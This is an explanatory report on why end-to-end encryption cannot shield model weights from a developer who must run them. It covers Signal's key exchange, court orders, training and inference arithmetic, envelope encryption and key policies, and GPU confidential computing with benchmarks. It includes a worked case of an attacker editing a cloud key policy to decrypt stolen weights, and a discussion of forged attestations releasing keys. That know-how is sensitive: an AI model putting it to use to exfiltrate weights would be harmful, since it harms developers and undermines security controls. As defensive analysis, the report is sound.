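# Why end-to-end encryption does not carry over to model weights a developer must run

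## How does end-to-end encryption work, and what are model weights?

End-to-end encryption scrambles data so that only the sender and the intended recipient can read it. The company that carries the data between them has no key to unscramble it. Apple's iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal all work this way by default, and billions of people use them. Such a company cannot give a court the readable text of a user's messages, even when ordered to.

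A government might want the weights of an AI developer's models just as much. Weights are the long lists of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. A developer cannot put its weights beyond the reach of any order, including one from its own government, by directly copying the messaging companies and never holding the keys. Training a model and answering customers' questions both require computing on the weights, and practical computation needs them decrypted.

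### One message, from phone to phone

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) points out that messages in an app go to the platform first and then to the recipient, though they seem to go straight from one person to another. Without further protection, the platform could read all of them. Encryption provides that protection by turning plaintext, which is readable data, into ciphertext, which looks like noise to anyone without the right key.

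Two phones need the same key, but everything they send each other passes through the company's server. *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) describes Signal's method, using the example of Alice writing to Bob. Bob's phone makes several key pairs, keeps the private keys, and uploads the public keys to the server, where anyone may fetch them. When Alice wants to write, her phone downloads a bundle of Bob's public keys, checks his digital signatures on them, and makes a new key pair for this exchange.

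Her phone then combines its own private keys with Bob's public ones, using a technique called Diffie–Hellman. In its simplest form, both sides know a number g. Alice picks a secret a and publishes g^a, and Bob picks a secret b and publishes g^b, with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Alice can compute (g^b)^a and Bob can compute (g^a)^b, which are the same number, while an onlooker who has only g^a and g^b has no practical way to find it. Signal uses a version built on elliptic curves. Alice's phone performs the operation three or four times with different pairs of keys, adds another secret, SS, which it sends to Bob under a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and mixes the lot into a single key:

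SK = KDF(DH1 ‖ DH2 ‖ DH3 ‖ SS)

Here the DH terms are the Diffie–Hellman results, the double bars mean joining them end to end, and KDF is a function that turns the joined string into 32 bytes. Alice's phone encrypts the message with SK, or a key derived from it, and sends the ciphertext to the server, which can store it until Bob's phone comes online. Bob's phone computes the same SK using its own private keys and decrypts the message. It then deletes any single-use private key it used, so that someone who later steals Bob's remaining keys cannot reconstruct that SK. Only public keys and ciphertext have passed through the server, and they are not enough to compute SK.

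Alice and Bob have no cryptographic guarantee of who is at the other end unless they compare their public keys through a separate channel, such as by scanning a code from each other's screens. Otherwise, a malicious server could have given Alice its own public key in place of Bob's.

### What the company can still hand over

The company cannot read the contents of messages, but it usually knows other things, and how much it knows depends on what it chose to collect. In reply to a court order, Signal (2021) stated that the only information it kept within the order's terms was the time a user created an account and the date the account last connected. Prosecutors seem to have adjusted their requests. Signal (2026) published a grand jury subpoena from the federal court in the District of Columbia that listed 37 phone numbers and asked only for those two items. Seven of the accounts did not exist,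 Signal had no relevant information on 24, and it supplied the data for the remaining six. Signal's *Government Requests* page lists a later subpoena from the same court under 3 November 2026.

WhatsApp also uses end-to-end encryption. It normally leaves messages on users' devices and holds them on its servers only in encrypted form during delivery, yet it can give authorities much more data than Signal can. *Lawful Interception of Communication by Security and Intelligence Organizations* (Geist, 2024) lists what WhatsApp can provide: the subscriber's name, email address, IP address and device type, the dates of joining and last use, profile photos, groups and contacts. On a valid order, WhatsApp will also start logging whom a user writes to or calls, and when. Canadian authorities sent it 1,149 legal requests and 1,710 emergency requests in the first half of 2022, and 83.7% of requests produced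 some data, but no message content.

This is possible because the company only carries messages between the "ends". *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), a draft for the body that standardises internet protocols, defines an end as something that sends or receives messages. Other systems on the path may help to move the messages along, but they are not ends. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues), which describes a standard for encrypted group chats, explains that even a hostile delivery service cannot recover a group's key, though it may be able to learn who belongs to the group or block changes to the membership.

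### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of connected units that do simple calculations. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by the weight of that connection, adds up the products, makes a small adjustment and passes the result on.

Training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of the model's connections in response to its mistakes, so that it performs better. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. These are specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do this arithmetic fast. Later stages refine the resulting base model for particular uses.

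Inference means running a trained model on new input. A chatbot's software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The numbers pass through the model's layers, the model produces a likely next token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Inference normally leaves the weights unchanged, but producing each token requires them.

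Weights are only one part of a model's parameters, as USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a US congressional commission, explains. The rest are biases and other values set by training. People discussing theft and seizure usually use "weights" to mean all the parameters. The largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters in mid-2025, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by an AI security company and an AI developer. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

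So someone can steal a model's weights, and a court can name them in an order. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes research know-how, by contrast, as scattered across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, with no single digital artifact to isolate. Some developers publish their weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with V4, and those weights are no longer secret. The problem concerns closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's app or programming interface.

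### The developer as endpoint

Data can be in three states, and encryption does a different job in each.

Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network. Usually it covers the link between a user and a company's server, which decrypts whatever arrives. End-to-end encryption is stricter because it protects the data all the way from one user to another.

Encryption at rest protects stored files. Someone who steals the disk gets only ciphertext, but even the owner has to decrypt a file before using it.

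Data in use is data in a processor and its memory during a computation. It is plaintext by default, even if it was encrypted on the way there. Confidential computing tries to protect data in use by running the computation in an isolated area of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot read.

End-to-end encryption lets only the users' own phones decrypt a message. The company can deliver ciphertext as easily as plaintext, so it doesn't need to read the message. The encryption does not protect data in use, because a message must be decrypted before anyone can read it.

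The developer cannot be shut out of the weights, because it is both sender and recipient. It creates them in training and uses them again each time a customer asks a question. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that inference, the process of running the model, "requires full access" to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. For example, if a weight is 0.7 and the incoming number is 3, the chip must produce 2.1. Ordinary encryption replaces 0.7 with a string of bits that bears no usable relation to it, so multiplying that string by 3 gives a meaningless result. Knodel and colleagues likewise observe that a model given an encrypted message as input cannot give a useful answer, which the mathematical definition of secure encryption guarantees. Homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted data, but in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed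 that AI inference demands.

A developer could make its customers the endpoints by sending them the weights to run on their own devices. But every customer would then have a copy of the weights the developer was trying to protect, and phones and laptops can run only smaller, weaker models.

Whether a developer can read its customers' questions is a separate issue. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the confidentiality of user data and of the model as independent, and a system may provide either or both. An AI company could be unable to see any prompts and still have the weights in a file that it can copy at will.

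### Keeping others out, and being unable to comply

Protecting weights can have either of two aims. The more common is to keep outsiders from getting them, as in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND on what it would take to protect weights from a range of malicious actors. With this aim, the developer is the party that needs protecting. It holds the keys, and it is fine for its authorised staff to be able to open the file.

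The other aim is for the developer to make itself unable to comply with an order, such as one from a court. This means keeping out its own staff too, because anyone who can open the file, even just to fix a fault, could also carry out the order.

Messaging companies use end-to-end encryption both to prevent theft and to make themselves unable to obey an order to hand over messages, which is probably why the two aims are so often confused. Someone who breaks into Signal's servers gets as little as a prosecutor with a subpoena. Encrypted disks, guarded buildings and careful vetting make model weights harder to steal, but they don't make the developer any less able to obey an order. Pattern Labs and Anthropic come closer to the second aim when they suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may wish to isolate its weights from the start of pre-training, so that even the owner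 has no direct access. However, they are concerned with theft by highly capable attackers, and a design that is good enough against a thief may still leave the owner a way to access the weights.

### Three kinds of order

It also matters what a government asks for, because a defence against one demand can be useless against another.

*Compelled disclosure* is a legal order to hand over data, keys or weights. The subpoena for the 37 Signal accounts is an example. An AI developer under such an order would have to hand over a copy of the weights, or the key to an encrypted copy.

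*Compelled alteration* is a legal order to change code, policy or the model itself. News reports in February 2025 said the British government had made such a demand, ordering Apple to open up its customers' encrypted backups. End-to-end encryption is a much weaker defense against orders like this than against orders to disclose data, because the company that carries the messages usually also writes the app. Knodel and colleagues note that the encryption doesn't stop an app from secretly sending plaintext copies elsewhere, and that an average user would hardly notice. Users rely on the company's decision not to build such an app and on the outside experts who examine popular ones. The equivalent for an AI developer might be an order to retrain a model so that it no longer refuses certain requests, or to rewrite the software that decides which machines receive the decryption key.

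*Compelled operation* is a legal order to run a model for the government, or on terms the government sets, without handing over the weights. Suppose a ministry orders a developer to run a million intercepted emails through its model and list the senders who seem likely to join a protest. A messaging company could do little to meet such a demand, since its servers mostly relay ciphertext. The AI developer already runs its model for customers every day, so it could obey even if it had made the weights impossible to copy.

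## Where do the weights and training data have to be in plaintext?

Weights have to be in plaintext on every machine that computes with them. For a large model, that includes many machines besides the servers that answer customers. Training data also has to be in plaintext during training, but running the model afterward doesn't require it. A developer can encrypt the files between uses, and their security then depends on who controls access to the decryption key.

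### One training step

Take a model with a single weight, 0.7, and one training example in which the input is 3 and the right answer is 2.4. A training step goes like this:

- Forward pass (run the model): 0.7 × 3 = 2.1
- Loss (measure the error): (2.1 − 2.4)² = 0.09
- Gradient (find how the loss changes as the weight rises): 2 × (2.1 − 2.4) × 3 = −1.8
- Update (move the weight a little): 0.7 − 0.01 × (−1.8) = 0.718

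The gradient is negative, so a larger weight gives a smaller loss. With the new weight the model outputs 2.154, which is closer to 2.4. If the weight is encrypted, the developer can't compute the first line, just as in inference, and the other three lines depend on it. Those three lines also depend on the 3 and the 2.4, which come from the training data.

A language model's loss depends on the probability it assigned to the actual next token in the text. To compute the gradients, the chips work backwards from that loss through the layers, using the weights again.

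The update is usually more elaborate too. Adam, a common method, keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square. *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for saving models during training, gives the rule as:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The training machines have to keep m and v from one step to the next, which makes the saved files much larger.

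### One generated token

Producing a token uses only the forward pass. Suppose the model's layers have turned a user's question into two numbers, 1 and 2, and there are only two possible next words. The weights for "Paris" are 0.5 and 0.9, so its score is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.3. The weights for "Rome" are 0.4 and 0.2, so its score is 0.8. A standard formula turns those scores into probabilities of 82% and 18%, and the software picks a word at random with those probabilities.

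Real models do this on a much larger scale. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model with published weights, has 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, and it uses 7,168 numbers where the example uses two. Scoring the whole vocabulary once takes over a billion multiplications, each with a different weight.

Some models use only part of their weights for each token. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It uses 16 of its 896 experts, and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, for each token. Keeping the other experts encrypted until a token needs them would gain little, because the machine would still need the key and different tokens go to different experts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) notes that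 the tokens in a training batch can together use all the experts. The same is true of the tokens on a server handling many customers at once.

### Training data

Software reads the training text several times before any GPU trains on it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers started with 252.6 billion documents, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam and repetitive documents, and used a classifier to keep only English documents. Then they looked for three kinds of duplicates: exact copies, near-copies that differed only in a header or footer, and passages that recurred across documents.

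Developers need training data in plaintext to remove duplicates and judge quality. Good encryption turns two identical documents into different ciphertexts, so software can't find duplicates by comparing ciphertexts. Judging quality requires examining the text even more closely. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes extracting the main text from web pages and fine-tuning language models to decide which documents to keep.

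The last step is tokenising, which turns the text into numbers. Anyone who has the list that matches numbers to tokens can turn them back into text, so tokenised data is still effectively plaintext.

Much of the raw training data is public. The more sensitive parts are licensed or private documents and the developer's choices about which data to keep. A trained model doesn't need its training data to answer questions, so a developer could delete the data, or encrypt it and take the key offline, and still serve customers. It could then no longer train on that data. The developer can't do the same with the weights of a model it is still running.

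### From pre-training to serving

During pre-training, the plaintext weights are in the memory of the training GPUs. No single GPU can hold a very large model, so the software splits it across many. Tao and colleagues ran a 1.2-trillion-parameter configuration on 512 GPUs.

Hardware fails often at this scale. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during a 54-day stretch of training Meta's Llama 3. Developers therefore save checkpoints, snapshots from which training can resume. The paper's own system frequently saves recent changes in the memory of the same machine and a neighbouring one, and less often sends a full snapshot to remote storage. A developer can encrypt the remote snapshot but has to decrypt it to resume training.

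Post-training puts the weights on more machines. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training machines adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which developers often run on separate GPUs. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends updated weights from the training GPUs to every GPU in the inference fleet, where each replica of the model has a full set of weights.

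Those other machines may belong to another company. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters, made for the programming tool Cursor. After every training step, the developers uploaded the weight changes to shared cloud storage. Another company, Fireworks AI, ran the inference on clusters in the United States and Europe, which downloaded the changes and rebuilt the full weights. Each upload was only a handful of gigabytes, because one step of reinforcement learning alters the weights very little. The files could have been encrypted in storage, but the clusters needed the weights in plaintext to run the model.

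Evaluation also requires working copies of the weights. To test a version of Composer 2 during training, the developers assigned GPUs to a separate deployment and copied that version's weights to it, sometimes from another region.

Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight in fewer bits. Suppose three weights are 0.70, −1.27 and 0.034. The software divides the largest absolute value, 1.27, by 127, the largest number that fits in a signed 8-bit integer. This gives a scale of 0.01. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 70, −127 and 3. Multiplying by the scale recovers 0.70, −1.27 and 0.03, so only the third weight has changed. The software must read the original weights to choose the scale and to round them. Some developers quantise during training. Moonshot AI, for example, trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward. Anyone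 with the compressed weights and their scales can run the model, so compression does not keep it secret.

Every replica that serves the model needs a complete set of usable weights for as long as it runs. Some replicas may be outside the developer's buildings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe deployments with cloud companies, at smaller sites near users and on customers' own premises. They also warn that if training ends outside an enclave, a plaintext copy normally remains in the developer's storage, and encrypting a second copy for the servers does not protect the first. They suggest either destroying the plaintext copy at once or training the model inside an enclave.

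### One trillion parameters in bytes

The size of these files depends on what they are for. A byte is eight bits, so a trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up one terabyte. A training checkpoint is much larger. Han and colleagues count 14 bytes per parameter for training with Adam and 16-bit weights:

| Contents | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
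| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| **Training checkpoint** | **14** | **14 TB** |
| **8-bit weights for serving** | **1** | **1 TB** |

The master weights are a more precise, 32-bit copy of the same parameters. The chips do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit weights because it's faster, but adding 0.0001 to a 16-bit 0.7 leaves it unchanged after rounding. The 32-bit copy lets such small updates add up.

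*LLMTailor* gives the same ratio, putting a checkpoint at no less than seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Tao and colleagues reduce the total from 14 bytes per parameter to 12 by leaving the 16-bit weights out of their checkpoints and rebuilding them from the master copy on loading. Their checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion parameters took up 1,863 GiB, or about 2 TB, which matches the 12-byte figure. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using the Muon training method for most of the model, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) notes that Muon needs only one running average. If that average has 32 bits, Muon saves another four bytes for each parameter it covers.

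Serving copies can also use less than one byte per parameter. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters should take up 1.4 TB, and the published files total 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026). Quantization scales and parts stored at higher precision probably account for most of the difference.

The 1 TB serving copy is enough to run the model without the rest of the checkpoint. Adam's averages matter for resuming training smoothly, and *LLMTailor* warns of spikes or noisy updates without them, but a government could still fine-tune the weights by restarting the averages from scratch. An order for the serving copy alone would therefore give it nearly everything it was likely to want.

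### Encryption at rest and the key policy

Developers can encrypt all these files while they are in storage. The usual method is envelope encryption, which uses two keys. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes it in two lines, which for a file of weights become:

encrypted weights = Encrypt(data key, weights)

wrapped key = Encrypt(master key, data key)

The data key can be just 32 bytes long, however large the file. Once it has been encrypted, or "wrapped", with the master key, the developer can safely store it next to the encrypted weights. The master key stays in a key management service. AWS's service keeps it in tamper-resistant hardware that never releases it unencrypted. To change the master key, the developer only has to wrap the data key again and does not have to re-encrypt the 14 TB of data.

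To load the model, a server sends the wrapped data key to the key management service. The service checks its policy, a list of rules about who may do what with the master key. If the policy allows the request, the service unwraps the data key and sends it back. The server then decrypts the weights into memory, where they stay in plaintext while the model runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of especially risky models keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This makes a stolen file harder to decrypt, but it doesn't protect the weights on servers that have already loaded the model.

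With this arrangement, nobody at the developer needs to know the master key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the condition for decrypting changes from "knowing the key" to "having authorization" in the service's policy. They give an example of how easily an attacker may get that authorization. The attacker takes over the administrator account of a developer that uses AWS, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, and identifies the master key that protects them. The account has no permission to decrypt with that key, but it does have permission to edit the policy. The attacker adds the missing permission and has the service decrypt the weights, without breaking the encryption.

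AWS's *Default key policy* also warns that a key's administrators, who cannot use it to decrypt anything under the standard settings, can change the policy to give themselves that permission. A customer who accidentally removes everyone's access can contact AWS Support to regain it. This can save a business from losing its data forever, but it also means that locking oneself out of the policy may not be final.

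An administrator acting under a court order could do what the attacker did. With encryption at rest, access to the weights depends on who controls the policy rather than who has the file. A government could order the developer to have its staff decrypt the weights or authorise someone else to. If nobody currently had permission to decrypt them, the order could first require a change to the policy. The developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't comply, because it makes such changes routinely.

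The cloud provider may also be able to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a provider running the key service essentially has access to it and could bypass the policy for releasing keys. They discuss moving the service to a machine the developer owns, which would protect it from a cloud provider acting under orders, but the developer would still control the key. A stricter policy could release the key only to an enclave whose attestation shows that it runs approved code. They point out that anyone allowed to edit the policy could still technically decrypt the weights.

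## How does confidential computing on GPUs hide weights while they are in use?

Confidential computing lets a chip work on weights in plaintext while keeping them from the people and software that run the machine. The hardware stops other software from reading the weights inside the chip and encrypts them when they leave it. On tuned systems, this usually slows inference by a few percent. In tests on eight GPUs, training steps took 11% to 24% longer. Training across many servers is harder because confidential mode on current hardware blocks the fastest route between them.

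### Getting a weight onto the GPU

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware among several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor can read all their memory, and so can an administrator who controls it.

The first step is to start a confidential virtual machine, using a feature that Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that the processor gives each of these machines its own temporary key. A circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor doesn't have the key, so it can read only ciphertext from that memory.

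The GPU then has to start in confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe in NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* how the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it. The GPU also turns on a firewall that blocks the host, meaning the server's own operating system and hypervisor, from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region that takes up most of its memory. Gu and colleagues, of IBM and Ohio State University, tested the firewall on an H100 by reading all of its roughly 4.2 million register addresses. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of them returned a non-zero value. With it on, only 1,042 addresses did, or about 0.02%, and the researchers asked NVIDIA to explain what those were for.

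Next, the driver, the software that controls the GPU from inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret with the GPU's firmware through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, as two phones do in Signal. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from that secret so that different kinds of traffic have different keys.

Before loading anything secret, the owner of the virtual machine should check its attestation and the GPU's. An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, that the hardware is genuine. It includes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the loaded code and settings. The check depends on the chip makers' signing keys staying secret. If the attestations match the policy, the key service can release the key to the weights, and software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights into the machine's private memory.

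The GPU cannot read that memory directly, so the driver encrypts the weights again, a piece at a time, and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both the driver and the GPU can reach. The GPU fetches each piece and decrypts it into its protected region, where it can compute with the weights.

The encryption method, AES-GCM, takes three inputs and gives two outputs:

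(ciphertext, tag) = AES-GCM(session key, counter, plaintext)

Both sides keep a copy of the counter and increase it after every message. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, the GPU rejects it because the counter has increased since then. The tag is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute, so the GPU also rejects altered ciphertext.

Confidential mode also restricts the tools engineers use to inspect a GPU. It disables JTAG, a standard debugging connection, and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. It turns off the performance counters because they could reveal what the GPU is doing. NVIDIA provides a developer mode that keeps the encryption but leaves the counters on. When the virtual machine shuts down, the hardware destroys the session keys, and the GPU wipes its memory before other software can read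 it.

### Where the weights are still plaintext

The H100's own memory holds the weights in plaintext. Gu and colleagues write that code and data "must ultimately be in plaintext" there for the GPU to process them. The firewall controls who can reach this memory but doesn't encrypt it. The memory chips are in the same package as the processor, and NVIDIA's design is not meant to stop an attacker who cuts the package open and probes the connections inside.

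Newer GPUs probably work the same way. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that both Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and their Blackwell successors decrypt data as it enters the protected region and then process it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured speed and did not test any security property.

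| Where the weights are | Form | What protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Ciphertext | The key service's policy |
| Virtual machine's memory chips | Ciphertext | A key held in the CPU |
| CPU cores and caches | Plaintext | The CPU's isolation of the virtual machine |
| Staging buffer and link to the GPU | Ciphertext | The session keys |
| GPU memory and cores | Plaintext | The firewall and the sealed package |
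| Links between GPUs, Hopper | Plaintext | Physical security only |
| Links between GPUs, Blackwell | Ciphertext | Keys shared between the GPUs |

All these protections guard against access from outside the virtual machine. Software running inside it can read the weights in plaintext, so anyone who can log in with enough privileges, or change what the machine runs, can copy them.

Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks in the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver encrypted the contents of its commands but left some details about them readable, and the time a large transfer took could reveal its size. Neither leak exposed any weights. However, NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software normally controls the transfer of weights. The researchers could see CUDA fetching encryption keys but couldn't confirm that it protected everything it should.

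### From one GPU to a rack

The first version of confidential mode on the H100 allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, far less than the 1 TB that a trillion-parameter model needs at 8 bits per weight. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode for eight Hopper GPUs. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Gu and colleagues attribute the omission to performance.

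The data that crosses NVLink depends on how the developer has split up the model. Often it is gradients and intermediate results, but it can be the weights themselves. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only a slice of the weights and the GPUs send one another their slices before each forward and backward pass. On Hopper, someone able to tap the links or switches between the GPUs could collect the model from these transfers.

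Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 list single-GPU confidential computing for one Blackwell model, the RTX PRO 6000, but by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid had tested the encrypted links on a server with eight B200s. They found that encryption reduced the links' bandwidth by 10% to 18%. Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, which is enough for the 1 TB model but slightly too little for Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of files. The newer B300 has more memory.

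Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reported that it is the first rack-scale system to encrypt every connection among them. By late 2026 NVIDIA was listing the rack as "Available Now", with 20.7 TB of GPU memory, enough to hold the entire 14 TB training checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" in confidential mode, but the product page gives no measurements for Rubin, so the best evidence on speed comes from Hopper and Blackwell.

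### The cost in speed

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports up to 98% of normal inference speed with confidential computing on. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, on a B300 server with Intel TDX, using 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%, and by more than 2% in 12 of the 14. The average loss was just under 4%, so 98% is better than the typical result, though the loss is still small.

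Independent results vary much more:

| Hardware | Model and task | Cost of confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, inference | 15% less throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, inference | 17% less throughput | Wang and colleagues |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, inference, standard software | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, inference, modified software | Under 1% in most tests | Asad and Grunseid |
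| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit training | 13% longer per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | Same model, 8-bit training | 24% longer per step | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, training | 11% longer per step | Asad and Grunseid |

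The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, which is part of Mozilla. The paper reports speed gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, calculated as percentages of the slower, confidential speed. Relative to normal speed, Mistral-7B slowed by 15%, from 1,459 tokens per second to 1,239. Users also waited longer for an answer to begin, by 22% with Mistral-7B and 28% with the Qwen model.

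Software explains much of the spread. The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, because the data there is already in plaintext. The delays come from communication with the CPU. To produce each token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of small jobs, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each submission:

added time per token ≈ number of jobs × 12 microseconds

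In one test with Qwen3.5-9B, the serving software sent the GPU about 185 jobs for each round of tokens. The delay added by confidential mode works out to 2.2 milliseconds per round, on top of the normal 4.5. Developers can avoid most of that delay by recording the whole series of jobs once and having the GPU replay it on a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the time in confidential mode from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

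The 34–39% loss with Qwen3-8B has a related cause. Normally, the GPU copies each finished token back to the CPU while starting on the next. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, and the loss almost disappeared. Untuned software could also explain part of the slowdown on the H100, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure where the time went.

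Loading the weights is slower too. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a GPU at 3.5 to 10 GB per second, against 51.6 GB per second normally. If eight GPUs loaded a 1 TB model in parallel, each would receive 125 GB, which would take 13 to 36 seconds instead of about 2.5. A server loads the weights only when it starts the model, so the delay hardly affects the cost of inference.

Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange gradients at every step. Before NVIDIA had released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, Lee and colleagues estimated the slowdown by writing their own encryption code for H100s. The GPUs passed gradients around a ring, encrypting them before each hop and decrypting them after it. With n GPUs, each exchange takes 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per GPU. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, needed 142 exchanges per step, so with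 four GPUs, each GPU performed 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations per step. Steps took almost 42 times as long as normal for that model and 8.68 times as long on average across all six models tested. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced GPT-2 XL's step time to about three times normal.

The 11% to 24% measured on Blackwell is far lower, probably because the links now encrypt data in hardware. The models and methods also differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. A 13% slowdown would stretch a 30-day training run to about 34 days. A developer could accept that if it valued the protection, but all the measured runs took place inside a single server.

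### Traffic between servers and racks

Frontier training needs many servers. Even the 512 GPUs that Tao and colleagues used would fill more than seven Vera Rubin racks, and the largest training runs use far more. NVLink encryption only covers traffic within a single server on Blackwell, and within a single rack on Vera Rubin.

Normally, a network card can copy data directly from one GPU's memory and send it to a GPU in another server. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on Blackwell blocks this route. The data must instead go from the GPU to its own CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the second GPU, passing through encrypted staging buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how this affects training. Lee and colleagues expected encryption on the CPU to be the main bottleneck.

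A developer can still move finished weights between data centres as encrypted files, because it doesn't need to do this constantly. Gradients are harder to move, because the GPUs often have to wait for them before starting the next step. The staging route carries at most about 10 GB per second for each GPU, so sending 100 GB would take ten seconds or more.

A standard called TDISP is meant to remove the need for staging buffers. It allows a confidential virtual machine to check a device, such as a GPU or network card, and then give it direct access to private memory over an encrypted connection. Blackwell's hardware supports TDISP, but the CPU, firmware and drivers must support it too. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell in early 2026, and Linux gained its first support for encrypting the connection that February. The system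 that Asad and Grunseid tested in June still lacked the necessary support.

NVIDIA offers network encryption for Vera Rubin through its DOCA software. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* gives the company's figure of up to 800 gigabits per second (100 GB per second), ten times the rate of the staging route. A fast encrypted network would remove much of the delay, but it wouldn't necessarily hide the data from the host. A network card that encrypts the data receives it in plaintext, so the virtual machine would have to verify the card and bring it inside the protected area, as it does with the GPU.

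## Who certifies that the hardware is genuine, and can that be forged or compelled?

The company that makes a chip certifies that it is genuine. For the hardware described so far, that means Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU. Any of these companies could certify a fake, and someone who saw only the attestation probably wouldn't notice. Outsiders can sometimes forge attestations too. In October 2025, researchers announced that they had used equipment costing under $1,000 to take a signing key from a fully updated Intel server, though they needed physical access to the machine.

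A forged attestation is useful to anyone who already has the encrypted weights, such as a government that has obtained the developer's stored files. The key service would release the key to an ordinary computer that looked like a protected machine. The computer's owner could then copy the whole model.

### From the chip's secret to the vendor's root key

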